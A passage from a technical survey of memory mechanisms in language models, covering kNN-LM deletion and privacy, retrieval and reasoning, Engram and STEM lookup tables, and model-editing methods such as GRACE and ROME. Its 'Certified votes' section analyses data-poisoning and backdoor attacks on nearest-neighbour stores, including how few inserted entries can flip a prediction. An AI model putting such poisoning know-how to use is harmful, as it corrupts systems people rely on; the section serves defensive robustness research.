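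Min and colleagues write that deleted data is "guaranteed not to contribute to any model predictions". This is true of the vote, because a search can't return a deleted entry. Deleting an entry affects the vote only in contexts where it was among the k nearest, and another entry then takes its place.

However, deleting text from the store doesn't guarantee that the system can no longer produce it. In the Louvre example, removing both "Paris" entries leaves the word with a probability of at least 0.3, because the model's weights still make it likely. SILO avoids this problem only if the model's training data contained no copy of the deleted text. The original kNN-LM did not avoid it, because its main experiment used the same data for the store and for training.

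The same text may also appear elsewhere in the store, so if a publisher asks for a novel's removal, the keeper also has to find the reviews that quote it. The keeper may need to rebuild the search index as well. Khandelwal and colleagues' program speeds up the search by grouping keys into 4,096 clusters, whose centres it learns from a sample of a million keys. If a deleted entry was in that sample, it can still slightly affect which neighbours the program finds until the index is rebuilt.

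SILO does not remove all legal risk, either. It can copy text that is still in the store, and its operator may need permission to put the text there. Min and colleagues argued in 2023 that crediting sources and removing text on request would strengthen a fair use defence under US copyright law.

The store can also leak private information. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023) found that a kNN-LM with a private store posed a greater risk than an ordinary model trained on the private data. Specific kinds of personal detail could be protected by removing them from the store and from the model that computes the vectors, and by using separate models for keys and queries. This eliminated the measured risk and raised perplexity only slightly, from 16.12 to 16.38. Protecting private text in general was harder. Using a public store and training the vector model on a mixture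 of public and private text reduced the risk but raised perplexity to 21.12. An operator can therefore delete a private record easily but faces more risk while the record is in the store.

### Why the store does little for reasoning

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts words (lower is better), and a store of examples can improve it without improving the model's answers to questions. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested three language models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, using two stores. One held 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other held 200 million from mathematics textbooks. Each store lowered perplexity on its own kind of text but raised it on the other kind, so adding examples does not always help.

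Geng and colleagues found small and uneven gains on simple tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. With the Wikipedia store, Llama 3 improved from 64.3% to 71.4% on one test of whether a statement follows from a text, but fell from 70.8% to 61.4% on another. Min and colleagues had reported a much larger average gain for SILO, from 57.0% to 71.1% across ten classification tasks. SILO's model was weaker and had been trained on unrelated kinds of text, so it had more room to improve.

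The results on reasoning were worse. Geng and colleagues ran the three models on 11 tests covering factual questions, common sense and mathematics. Adding the Wikipedia store lowered the score in 27 of the 33 comparisons, usually by less than one percentage point. On a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered Llama 2's score from 14.8% to 12.1%. The textbook store lowered that score by less.

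Individual mistakes suggest why. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, one model correctly answered "Tesco" without the store but "Asda" with it, because a stored news article contained the phrase "Supermarket giant Asda". The context was similar, but a supermarket giant is not necessarily the largest chain. Another question was which actor had appeared in both *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*. The nearest entries were about the cast of *Stargate SG-1*, and no single entry combined the two facts.

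A third question was how many instruments are in a list of three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. Without the store, the model correctly answered 11, but with it, the model answered 10. The neighbours came from unrelated textbook passages in which the next word was a number, so they could help the model predict that a number came next, but not which number was correct.

Geng and colleagues tested whether poor retrieval was the cause by putting the test questions and their answers in the store, so that the right answer was always among the neighbours. Accuracy rose from 55.8% to 95.6% on multiple-choice science questions, but it reached only 46.4% on questions about facts in Wikipedia (up from 23.6%) and 49.9% on questions that combine several facts (up from 25.1%).

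Geng and colleagues take this as evidence that even perfect retrieval isn't enough. But the mixing rule may explain part of the result. They gave the store a weight of at most 0.3, so even a unanimous vote for the right word couldn't overturn a wrong first choice that led it by more than 0.43. They tried other weights on two of the reasoning tests and found that the best was close to zero. However, they used the ordinary Wikipedia store, so this doesn't establish the best weight for a store that contains the answers.

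*Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?* (2022) compared several systems that use retrieval, and kNN-LM did worst even at language modelling, the task it was designed for. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) found that a store can lower perplexity and still make longer generated passages worse. A perplexity test uses human-written text as context, but when the system generates text, an odd word choice becomes part of the next query and can lead to worse neighbours.

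*kNNProxy* (April 2026), which uses the method to detect machine-written text, still listed multi-step reasoning and rare words as its weak points. But Geng and colleagues tested small models and fairly small stores, and their results may not hold for today's much larger models. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) argues that retrieval helps with difficult reasoning tests. Retrieval covers more than nearest-neighbour voting, though, and a model that reads whole passages can combine them in ways that a vote on the next word can't.

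### Training a network to imitate the store

The store is also large and slow to search. If each context vector has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, 5 billion entries take about 40 TB. Compression greatly reduces this, and Geng and colleagues fitted their 610 million entries into 44 GB. *MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the store with a trained network.

The network was trained to predict the neighbours' votes from the context vector. The votes came from looking up the neighbours of every context in the training text, leaving out the context's own entry. The network takes up 4 GB instead of 40 TB, and the combined system runs 5.6 times as fast as a kNN-LM. On five sets of factual questions, it improved one model's accuracy by a relative 12.3%.

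*Memory Decoder* (2025) also trains an imitation of the store, and claims that this adds facts while preserving the original model's ability to reason. In a case study, the imitation raised the probability of the name "Jacobi" from 1.57% to 68.94%. This illustrates the gain in recall, but a few examples can't establish that reasoning is unharmed.

Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, applied the method to a store of 207 billion entries. They trained a memory network with 6.9 billion weights and mixed its predictions with those of a language model with 410 million. This raised the smaller model's average score on 17 tests from 29.86 to 37.34. Because most of the pair's weights are in the memory network, a single model with 12 billion weights is a more useful comparison. That model scored 37.24, slightly below the pair, which has 39% fewer weights in total. Scores improved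 most on tasks that depend on knowledge, which agrees with the earlier finding that stores help more with recall than with reasoning.

An imitation loses the main auditing advantages. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classes the store in a kNN-LM as explicit memory because its contents stay in a separate repository that the system can search. The imitations have no such repository after training, so, as with any other trained network, their outputs can't be traced to source passages, and deleting a passage requires retraining.

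### Certified votes

When the stored examples themselves decide an answer, researchers can sometimes prove how many bad entries the answer can withstand. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives such a proof for systems that choose a label by majority vote, assuming that an attacker can insert, change or delete a limited number of examples.

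Suppose a system uses the 11 nearest examples to label a message as safe or unsafe, and the vote is 8 to 3 for "safe". An attacker inserts an example labelled "unsafe" that is close enough to the message to replace the most distant of the 11. In the worst case, the replaced example was labelled "safe", so the vote becomes 7 to 4. A second inserted example can make it 6 to 5, and a third can make it 5 to 6. The attacker therefore needs at least three inserted examples to change the outcome, whatever they contain.

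If the leading label has s_a votes, the second has s_b, and a tie would go against the leader, the number of changes the answer can withstand is

⌈(s_a − s_b)/2⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here it is ⌈5/2⌉ − 1 = 2. The same limit applies if the attacker changes or deletes existing examples. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer with eight votes is just as secure as a right one.

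The top label must lead by more than 2,000 votes to withstand 1,000 changes. Jia and colleagues therefore used up to 5,000 neighbours in their image tests. More neighbours make the vote harder to overturn but include less similar examples, which lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

Another version counts every example within a fixed distance, however many there are. This allows a stronger proof when several answers are considered together. An attacker limited to three changes might be able to alter either of two answers but not both, so the joint proof can count one of them as safe. In tests on handwritten digits with 1,000 changed examples, the joint proof raised the guaranteed accuracy by 15.1%. The guaranteed accuracy was 22.9% and 40.8% higher than with two earlier methods that train many separate classifiers and let them vote.

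All these proofs assume the attacker can't alter the distance measure. In their main tests, Jia and colleagues used a fixed formula to describe images by the directions of their edges. They avoided vectors from a trained network because somebody might have poisoned its training data. When they used such a network on small colour photographs, the guaranteed accuracy with 500 changed examples improved by 43.0%, but they had to assume the network hadn't been poisoned.

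If a system learns its distance measure from the same examples that vote, changing one example can shift the vectors of all the others. The message might then get 11 different neighbours, so the count of 8 to 3 no longer limits the effect of that change. If the network is frozen, the proof holds again for changes to the store. An auditor can read the 11 examples but still has to trust that the network places the right ones close together, because its weights don't give a readable reason for their closeness.

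A kNN-LM also lacks this certificate because its neighbours' votes have unequal weights. In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, a single neighbour had 99.8% of the vote, so one inserted entry could reverse the store's prediction. The weaker limit from the mixing formula still holds. With λ at 0.25, the inserted entry can't change any word's probability by more than 0.25 in a given context. This limit assumes the attacker can alter only the store and not the language model, which supplies the distance measure and the other three quarters of the prediction.

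## Lookup tables built into language models

Several language models described in 2026 have lookup tables inside the network, so later layers process what the tables return. Their developers wanted to store more knowledge without adding much computation for each word. The design also draws on the older idea that ordinary transformer layers already work as a kind of memory. A nearest-neighbour language model, by contrast, keeps its stored examples outside the network and consults them only when it chooses the next word.

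### Feed-forward layers as memories

A transformer represents each position in a text by a vector called the hidden state, which its layers repeatedly update. Attention layers bring in information from other positions, and feed-forward layers then process each position separately. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed reading a feed-forward layer as a key-value memory. Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, write this reading as

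y = Σ φ(k_i · x) · v_i,

where x is the hidden state, y is the layer's output, and k_i and v_i are the learned keys and values. The function φ determines how much each match counts.

Suppose φ replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. For the state (1, 2), the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) give dot products of 1, 2 and −1, so their values get weights of 1, 2 and 0. If the first two values are (3, 0) and (0, 1), the output is (3, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2), which is not among the stored values.

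Geva and colleagues found that keys tend to respond to recognisable patterns in text. The matching values, especially in the upper layers, tend to raise the probability of words that often follow those patterns. Later researchers identified units linked to particular facts, traced the recall of facts to specific feed-forward layers, and changed some of the facts a model recalls by editing those layers. Facts therefore seem to be at least partly localised in these layers.

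However, a feed-forward layer lacks most of what makes a table easy to audit. It doesn't require an exact match, so every key with a positive dot product contributes, and a layer can have many keys (16,384 in one version of Google's Gemma 3n). The layer adds the values together, and changing one affects every input that gives its key some weight. Layers also pack many concepts into relatively few dimensions, so a single key or value may serve several unrelated purposes.

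### How Engram looks up a phrase

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that transformers waste computation recognising fixed phrases. They cite an earlier experiment on how a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". After two layers, the hidden state at "Wales" represented a country in the United Kingdom. By the fourth layer it represented a royal title, and it did not represent Diana herself until the sixth. A lookup table could supply information about the whole phrase at once.

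Their table, Engram, comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University. It works in four steps.

The first step merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a preceding space, so "Apple" and "apple" get the same number. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens by 23%. It also discards some useful distinctions, since "Polish" and "polish" would get the same number.

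Engram then forms one key from the last two tokens and another from the last three. If each word is one token, a text ending in "the Milky Way" gives the keys "milky way" and "the milky way". Earlier text does not affect which rows the model reads.

Next, eight hash functions convert the pair into eight row numbers, each for a separate table, and another eight do the same for the triple. The model fetches these 16 rows and joins them into one vector. Training sets the values in the tables along with the model's other weights.

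The rows don't store the phrases they belong to, so Engram can't detect a hash collision. The merged vocabulary has about 99,000 tokens, which can form nearly 10 billion pairs. The tables in one 27-billion-weight model have about 2.26 million rows each, so an average row serves over 4,000 possible pairs or over 400 million possible triples, though most of these never occur in real text. Engram uses several hash functions, so two phrases that share a row in one table will almost never share all eight rows. The combination of rows therefore identifies a phrase almost perfectly.

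In the last step, the hidden state determines how much of the retrieved vector to admit. Engram computes a key k from the vector, scales both k and the hidden state h to a standard size, and calculates a gate:

α = σ(h · k / √d),

where d is the length of the hidden state and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A score of 3 gives a gate of 0.95, and a score of −3 gives 0.05. The model multiplies a second vector, also computed from the retrieved rows, by α and adds the result to the hidden state. If a collision has brought in something irrelevant, training should have taught the model to keep the gate nearly closed. But the gate never reaches exactly zero, and no rule guarantees that it will be small when it should be.

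The actual design is harder to trace because it splits the hidden state into four parallel streams, each with its own gate, and mixes in the results from three, six and nine tokens earlier. An effect at one position can therefore come from rows the model read at four different positions.

### Comparison with models of the same size

Cheng, Tian and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model. In this type of transformer, the feed-forward layers consist of many smaller networks called experts, only a few of which run for each token. This model had 72 experts per layer. For the Engram version, they removed 17 from each layer and used the freed weights for tables at layers 2 and 15 of the 30-layer network. Both models had 26.7 billion weights, used 3.8 billion for each token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. A third model had the same network as the Engram version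 but larger tables, for a total of 39.5 billion weights.

| Test (score in %) | No table | Table, same total size | Larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Facts, many of them obscure (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 55.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
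| Mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

At equal size, the model with a table gained more in reasoning than in trivia, and its PopQA score hardly changed, although one would expect a memory to help most with facts. It was also better at finding several items in a long text (97.0%, up from 84.2%). Cheng, Tian and colleagues suggest that the table handles short phrases, leaving the attention layers free for more distant connections.

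The table could not replace the experts. Smaller models of fixed total size predicted best when the table held 20–25% of the weights that are idle for any given token. At about 60%, they predicted no better than a model without a table.

Other teams have had mixed results at smaller scales. In *FactorEngram*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added their own reproduction of Engram to a transformer with 1 billion weights. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 15.60 with the table and 15.57 without it, and average accuracy on other tests was 55.8% with it and 55.6% without. In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that Engram lowered the average score of a model with 0.92 billion weights from 45.6% to 45.0%, but raised that of a model with 2.8 billion weights from 52.0% to 52.4%. They suspect the smaller model's tables had too many collisions.

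### What the table takes over

Two analyses support the idea that Engram reduces the processing that the early layers have to do. Cheng, Tian and colleagues converted the hidden state after each layer into a prediction of the next word. With Engram, the predictions approached the model's final answer in fewer layers. They also compared hidden states at the ends of names in the Engram model and a model without a table. The states at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the other model. This similarity doesn't prove that the layers do the same job.

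Cheng, Tian and colleagues also switched the table off in the finished model. The model kept 29–44% of its original scores on factual tests, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the supplied text. They conclude that the table is the main store of factual knowledge. The test can't fully establish this, because the rest of the model had learned to work with the table and might have stored more facts itself if it had trained without one. They acknowledge that switching off the table creates a mismatch with training, so they concentrate on these two kinds of test.

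Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, did the same with three much more capable models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses Engram, while LongCat-Flash-Lite adds rows from its table to the model's input before the first layer. In each pair of scores, the first is for the complete model and the second is for the model without its table.

| Model | Obscure facts (PopQA) | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
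|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.2 / 20.9 | 88.2 / 82.2 | 96.4 / 95.8 | 97.6 / 90.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3 / 26.6 | 86.8 / 85.9 | 87.6 / 83.0 | 95.7 / 94.5 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 26.6 / 11.8 | 80.8 / 28.5 | 90.8 / 13.0 | 68.9 / 9.1 |

DeepSeek's model lost over half its score on obscure facts but almost nothing in school mathematics, which agrees with the earlier experiment. It still answered a fifth of the PopQA questions, so it also stores facts outside the table. LongCat's model failed at almost everything, more likely because every later layer received input unlike any in its training than because the table stored its arithmetic.

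### STEM and the Spain–Germany swap

STEM, from Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, uses a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary, so it needs no hashing and has no collisions. The table replaces part of a feed-forward layer. In many newer models, this layer weights each value v_i by the product of two numbers, both computed from the hidden state. The first measures how well the hidden state matches the key k_i, and the second acts as a gate. STEM takes the first number from the current token's row instead. The token "Spain" therefore always has the same list of numbers, and the context affects only the gates.

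Sadhukhan and colleagues also tried replacing the gate instead of the match, but average accuracy in a small model fell from 49.7% to 49.1%. Replacing the match in a third of the layers raised it to 50.9%, and in half of them to 54.2%. In a larger model, STEM raised the average from 55.8% to 56.6%. These comparisons are less strict than Engram's because the tables made the models much bigger. The larger one grew from 1.5 billion weights to 6.75 billion, although it used slightly fewer for each token. STEM beat a small mixture-of-experts model of similar total size by only 0.3 percentage points.

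Because each row belongs to one token, Sadhukhan and colleagues could swap one token's row for another's. They gave a model the prompt "The capital of Spain is" and replaced the row for "Spain" with the row for "Germany" in every STEM layer, leaving the prompt and the layers without STEM unchanged. The most likely next word changed from "Madrid" to "Berlin", and the leading probabilities closely matched those for a prompt that named Germany.

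Names with different numbers of tokens need an extra step, such as repeating some of the new rows or averaging them. After such edits, a prompt asking for the capital of the United States of America produced a paragraph about Prague in one case and London in another. Replacing the rows for "United States" with those for "California" also produced a description of Sacramento. The text changed subject convincingly but was not always accurate. The Prague paragraph wrongly places the Charles Bridge between the Old Town and the Jewish ghetto, when it crosses the river from the Old Town to the Lesser Town.

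Sadhukhan and colleagues describe such edits as highly reliable, with little unintended change. Their evidence is a handful of examples, all about countries or states. They don't report a success rate over many edits or any measurement of side effects. They also say that averaging works across a broad range of examples but don't report how many they tried.

The model looks up the row for "Spain" only when the text contains that token, so editing the row can't change what the model computes for any other text. This locality is exact and needs no testing. The text includes the model's own reply, so the edit takes effect if the model writes "Spain" itself. In texts that contain the token, the edit isn't confined to one fact, and the German row may also change the model's answers about Spain's language, neighbours and history. "Spanish" and "Madrid" keep their own rows, so the model may still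 identify Madrid as the Spanish capital.

Swapping rows is therefore a poor way to correct a single fact. If Spain moved its capital to Seville, no existing row would represent a country like Spain in everything but its capital. Somebody would have to compute a new row and then check what else it changed.

### Other ways to fill the rows

Engram's gate admits or suppresses a phrase's whole vector, which is a problem for phrases with more than one meaning. Yang and colleagues give the example of "the bank". In their FactorEngram design, each row of the lookup table holds weights for a shared set of component vectors, and each component has its own gate. For instance, "the bank" might have a weight of 0.8 for a component related to money and 0.6 for one related to rivers. In a sentence about loans, gates of 0.9 and 0.1 would reduce these weights to 0.72 and 0.06.

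With a billion-weight transformer, FactorEngram matched the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' reproduction of Engram on ordinary tests and was much better at finding items in long texts. On the hardest long-text test, it scored 44.2%, compared with 16.6% for the Engram reproduction and 25.7% for the plain transformer.

An auditor could examine the components one at a time, and training encourages each phrase to use only a few of them. But the components have no labels, so someone would first have to work out what each one represents, if anything recognisable. Editing a component also affects every phrase that uses it. Pairs and triples of tokens still get their weights from hashed tables, so unrelated phrases can collide.

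Memory Grafting avoids collisions for common phrases. Cheng, Guan and colleagues took the million most frequent phrases of each length from two to four tokens, ran each phrase through another language model, the donor, and stored the donor's hidden state at the end of the phrase as a table row. Building the 3 million rows took about three hours on one graphics processor, and the rows stayed fixed while the new model trained. The new model uses the longest exact match it finds, or an ordinary Engram table if there is none.

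In the 2.8-billion-weight model, this raised the average score to 53.9%, from 52.4% with Engram alone. The two models had about the same number of trainable weights, but the grafted one could also draw on about 12 billion fixed numbers from the donor. The improvement depended on the donor, and rows from the model GLM-4.7-Flash helped little, apparently because many phrases had nearly identical vectors.

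Memory Grafting is closer to a conventional lookup table than Engram is. An auditor can list all the stored phrases, tell whether the model found a match, and edit one phrase's row without affecting another's. They also know which model produced each row, but they can't read the row itself, which may carry over that model's mistakes. Cheng, Guan and colleagues measured predictions at matched phrases and found that the rows changed the probabilities of the next word.

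Developers can also compress a table after training. Han and colleagues reduced the tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 203 GB to 51 GB by storing each row as a scale factor and a short code that uses about two bits per number. A small shared program reconstructs a row when the model needs it. The model's average score over 40 tests was 79.8% before compression and 79.9% after. But LongCat's model fell from 68.9% to 63.4% on a programming test, a loss of about nine of the 164 problems.

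A reconstructed row differs slightly from the original, and this error passes through the later layers and can affect the final prediction. The size of the error is a poor predictor of its effect on the output. Han and colleagues compared a scale factor that made the reconstructed numbers as close as possible to the originals with one that restored the row's original length. The second produced larger errors in the rows but changed the model's output probabilities 6% less for Qwen's model and 8% less for LongCat's. An auditor who approved one version of a model therefore has to test the outputs of a compressed version too, rather than just check that its rows are close to the originals.

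### What an auditor can trace

Anyone with a text and Engram's hash functions can work out which rows the model reads, without running the model. The 27-billion-weight version reads 16 rows at each of two layers, or 32 for every token, and always reads the same rows for the same text. A feed-forward layer has no such list, because the weight on each of its values depends on the hidden state and many values contribute at once. An auditor can also check whether an edited row could affect a particular text, since the edit has no effect if none of the text's phrases map to that row.

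The list of rows shows what the model looked up but doesn't explain its answer, because a phrase retrieves the same 16 rows whether the model's statement about it is true or false. The gates show how much of the retrieved vector the model used. Cheng, Tian and colleagues found high gate values at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". However, the model computes eight gates for each token, and not all show an interpretable pattern. The published examples use the gates that best matched recognisable phrases.

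A row also can't be traced back to a source document. Training adjusted it whenever any phrase that maps to it appeared, so it may combine the effects of thousands of unrelated passages. An auditor who wanted to delete a fact about a princess would have to change rows that other phrases also map to, and the model might still produce the fact from its other weights.

An auditor could set the rows for a phrase to zero and see how the answer changes. This would measure the rows' effect in one context, but it wouldn't limit how large the effect could be in others. The mixing formula in a nearest-neighbour language model provides such a limit, but Engram has no equivalent. Engram's first table adds its vector at layer 2 of 30, and nobody has proved how much the remaining layers can amplify a change to one row. The model can still produce any word in its vocabulary, including names that no row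 was trained on.

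## Correcting a model with a list of stored exceptions

Swapping a token's row in STEM affects every text that contains the token, which is too broad for most corrections. An operator who finds one wrong answer in a deployed model usually wants to change only that answer. One way to do this is to leave the trained weights unchanged and attach a list of exceptions that the model checks on every input.

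### How GRACE stores a correction

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) attaches a list of stored exceptions to a single layer of a language model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation (the vector of numbers arriving from the layer below) for an input that the model got wrong. The value is another vector, which a short training run adjusts until the layers above turn it into the corrected answer. The radius sets how close another activation must be to the key for the entry to apply.

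For a new input with activation h, the program finds the nearest key k_i. The layer's output is then

v_i if distance(h, k_i) < ε_i, and f(h) otherwise,

where v_i is the stored value, ε_i is the entry's radius and f is the original layer. In models that generate text, the value replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt.

The program updates the list whenever an operator reports an error. Suppose the list has one entry, and both it and any new entry start with a radius of 1. If the new error's activation is more than 2 away from the existing entry's key, the areas covered by the two entries can't overlap, so the program adds a separate entry. If it is closer and has the same correct answer, the program widens the existing entry's radius to 2 instead of adding another. If it is closer but has a different correct answer, the program adds an entry and sets both radii to half the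 distance between the keys. With keys 0.8 apart, each radius becomes 0.4, so a rewording 0.6 from the old key may lose its correction.

As written, these rules fail when a fact changes twice. If an operator enters the same question again with a newer answer, the distance to the old key is 0 and both radii become 0. No activation can be closer than that, so neither correction applies and the model returns to its original answer. Deleting the old entry first avoids this.

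### What the list leaves unchanged

GRACE guarantees locality in the sense that the list does not change the output for any input whose activation falls outside every radius.

The list doesn't affect the layers below it, so they produce the same activation h for the input as before. Because h is outside every radius, the layer still computes f(h). The layers above are also unchanged and receive the same vector, so they produce the same output. When a model writes a longer text, the same argument applies to each word in turn, as long as no activation falls inside a radius and any random choices are the same. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports the expected result in practice: with GRACE attached, a model's score on Wikipedia text matched the original's to sixteen digits.

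The proof doesn't show that a reworded question falls inside the radius or that an unrelated one falls outside it. Suppose the company Acme has appointed a new director, Lopez, and the list's only entry is for "Who is the director of Acme?", with a radius of 1.

| Question | Distance from the key | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Acme's director? | 0.6 | The stored value applies, and the model probably answers "Lopez" |
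| Acme is run by whom? | 1.3 | The original model runs and names the old director |
| Who designed the town hall? | 0.9 | The stored value applies, and the model may answer "Lopez" |

No radius handles all three questions correctly, because any radius that includes the rewording at 1.3 also includes the unrelated question at 0.9. Even the question at 0.6 may not get the right answer, because the training run fitted the value to the original wording and the layers above also use the other words in the prompt.

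### Results over long sequences of edits

Hartvigsen and colleagues corrected three models one error at a time. After the last edit, they tested each model on the inputs used for editing and on a sample of data from its original task.

| Model and task | Edits | Entries | Editing data, before and after | Original task, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, factual questions (F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer) | 1,000 | 137 | 0.31 / 0.96 | 0.72 / 0.69 |
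| BERT, topics of US Supreme Court cases (accuracy) | 381 | 252 | 0.55 / 0.82 | 0.99 / 0.81 |
| GPT-2 XL, biographies (perplexity, lower is better) | 1,392 | 1,341 | 132.7 / 7.1 | 16.0 / 15.8 |

Ordinary training on each error as it arrived did worse on the factual questions, scoring 0.82 on the edits and 0.56 on the original task. Periodic retraining on all past errors raised the score on the edits to 0.99 but lowered the score on the original task to 0.27.

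GRACE never changes the weights, so any loss on the original task must come from inputs that fell inside a stored exception's radius. Accuracy on the older court cases dropped by 18 percentage points, which means at least 18% of those cases triggered an exception meant for other inputs. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) reports a similar problem, with successive GRACE edits lowering three code-writing models' scores by 0.05 to 0.19 on tasks the edits should not have affected.

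In a longer test, Hartvigsen and colleagues made 3,000 edits to T5 and held back some rewordings of each question. Larger starting radii covered more of these rewordings and needed fewer entries, but they reduced performance on the original task more. Edits in the middle layers carried over to rewordings, while those in a late layer did not.

A correction also doesn't update other answers that depend on it. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of changing a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, which would leave its answer about the second-to-last pandemic unchanged.

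### Using a classifier to decide when an exception applies

SERAC handles some of these consequences by storing each correction as text. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a stored question about who the UK prime minister is, with the answer "Boris Johnson". For each stored correction, a trained classifier estimates the probability that it is relevant to the user's question. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a small second language model generates the answer from that correction and the question. Otherwise the original model answers. The locality proof therefore still works, with the classifier's decision in place of the radius.

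The second model can answer "Where is Boris Johnson the prime minister?", even though the stored answer would be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues compared SERAC with a simple cache that returns the stored answer whenever the activation is close enough. With ten corrections in memory, SERAC answered 98.6% of ordinary rewordings correctly and the cache 94.4%. On a harder set that included implied facts and true-or-false questions, SERAC got 91.3% and the cache 51.5%. SERAC also wrongly changed fewer answers to similar-looking questions (2.8%, compared with 13.2% for the cache).

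Most of SERAC's errors came from the classifier. It recognised 85.5% of the hard questions to which a correction applied. In a fact-checking test, it rejected only 70.6% of closely related claims that a correction did not cover. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that some classifiers may have difficulty distinguishing statements that differ only in a number, such as 105,000 and 111,000 coronavirus deaths. The classifier also needs a training set of corrections paired with questions inside and outside their scope, whereas GRACE needs only the error and the right answer.

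### Why rewordings miss the list

In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that a list like GRACE's stores questions without capturing their meaning. They made 1,000 successive corrections to Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights. GRACE kept 93% of the corrections and changed no unrelated answers, but only 8% of reworded questions got the corrected answer. Varying the starting radius from 1 to 500 made little difference, because conflicts between neighbouring entries soon shrank the radii. They also suspect that the activation at the last token represents a question's meaning poorly in models of this type.

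The same paper introduces WISE, which copies part of one feed-forward layer and trains only the copy on the corrections. For each input, WISE compares the outputs of the copy and the original, and uses the copy if they differ by more than a threshold. In the same test, 77% of the corrections and 72% of the rewordings succeeded, again with no change to unrelated answers. WISE therefore lost more of the original corrections than GRACE did. Its corrections also share one set of weights, so nobody can simply delete one of them.

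The best reply to this criticism keeps the list but changes how the program matches a question to an entry. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) builds each key from the last part of the prompt instead of a single token. It scales all keys and queries to the same length, so only their direction matters. Before looking for a match, the program uses one step of the continuous Hopfield update to move the query part of the way towards the most similar keys. The update pulls a reworded question mainly towards one key, and an unrelated question weakly towards many.

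The program takes only one update step because repeated updates would pull every query towards the stored keys, even unrelated queries. This convergence is useful for repairing a damaged pattern, but here it would stop the corrections from being local to the stored exceptions.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, after 1,000 corrections. The last three methods change the model's own weights.

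| Method | Corrected questions | Rewordings | Unrelated questions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| HoReN | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| ROME | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| UltraEdit | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

HoReN's three scores all stayed above 0.89 after 50,000 corrections. This is good evidence that GRACE's trouble with rewordings came from its keys and not from keeping a list. But the unrelated questions in this test are quite different from the corrected ones, which makes it easier to leave their answers unchanged. HoReN's list is also a little less local than GRACE's, because each new entry slightly changes how every query moves before matching.

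### Editing the weights instead

ROME and related methods use the interpretation of a feed-forward layer as a key-value memory. They find the vector k that represents a question inside the layer and change the layer's output matrix W so that k leads to a new value. In its simplest form, the change is

W′ = W + (v_new − v_old) kᵀ / ‖k‖²,

where v_old is the layer's current output for k and v_new is the desired one. For any other input, with vector k′, the output moves by

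(v_new − v_old) · (k · k′) / ‖k‖².

If the last fraction is 0.1, the other input receives a tenth of the correction. It receives none only if k and k′ are perpendicular. The methods use statistics about typical inputs to reduce this overlap, but they do not guarantee that the output stays the same outside any radius.

Standard tests can miss the side effects of an edit because they check only a limited set of related facts. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added small random changes to the vectors that represent a prompt and compared GPT-2 XL's internal state before and after editing. A stability score of 100 means the state points in the same direction as before. AlphaEdit succeeded on 99.6% of the edits in a standard test but scored only 67.7 for stability, and ROME scored 54.1. These scores measure changes inside the model, so they don't show how many answers became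 wrong.

Edits can also destroy one another as they accumulate. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each edit tends to enlarge the matrix, which leads the method to choose a larger value for the next edit, and that the resulting growth is roughly exponential. After 19,086 edits with a method called MEMIT, Llama 3 scored 1.0% on the edited questions, down from 36.1% before editing. Rescaling every new value to a fixed length raised the score to 93.2%. On a second dataset, with 20,877 edits, the rescaled method scored 98.0% on the edits, but its score on facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.8% to 60.4%.

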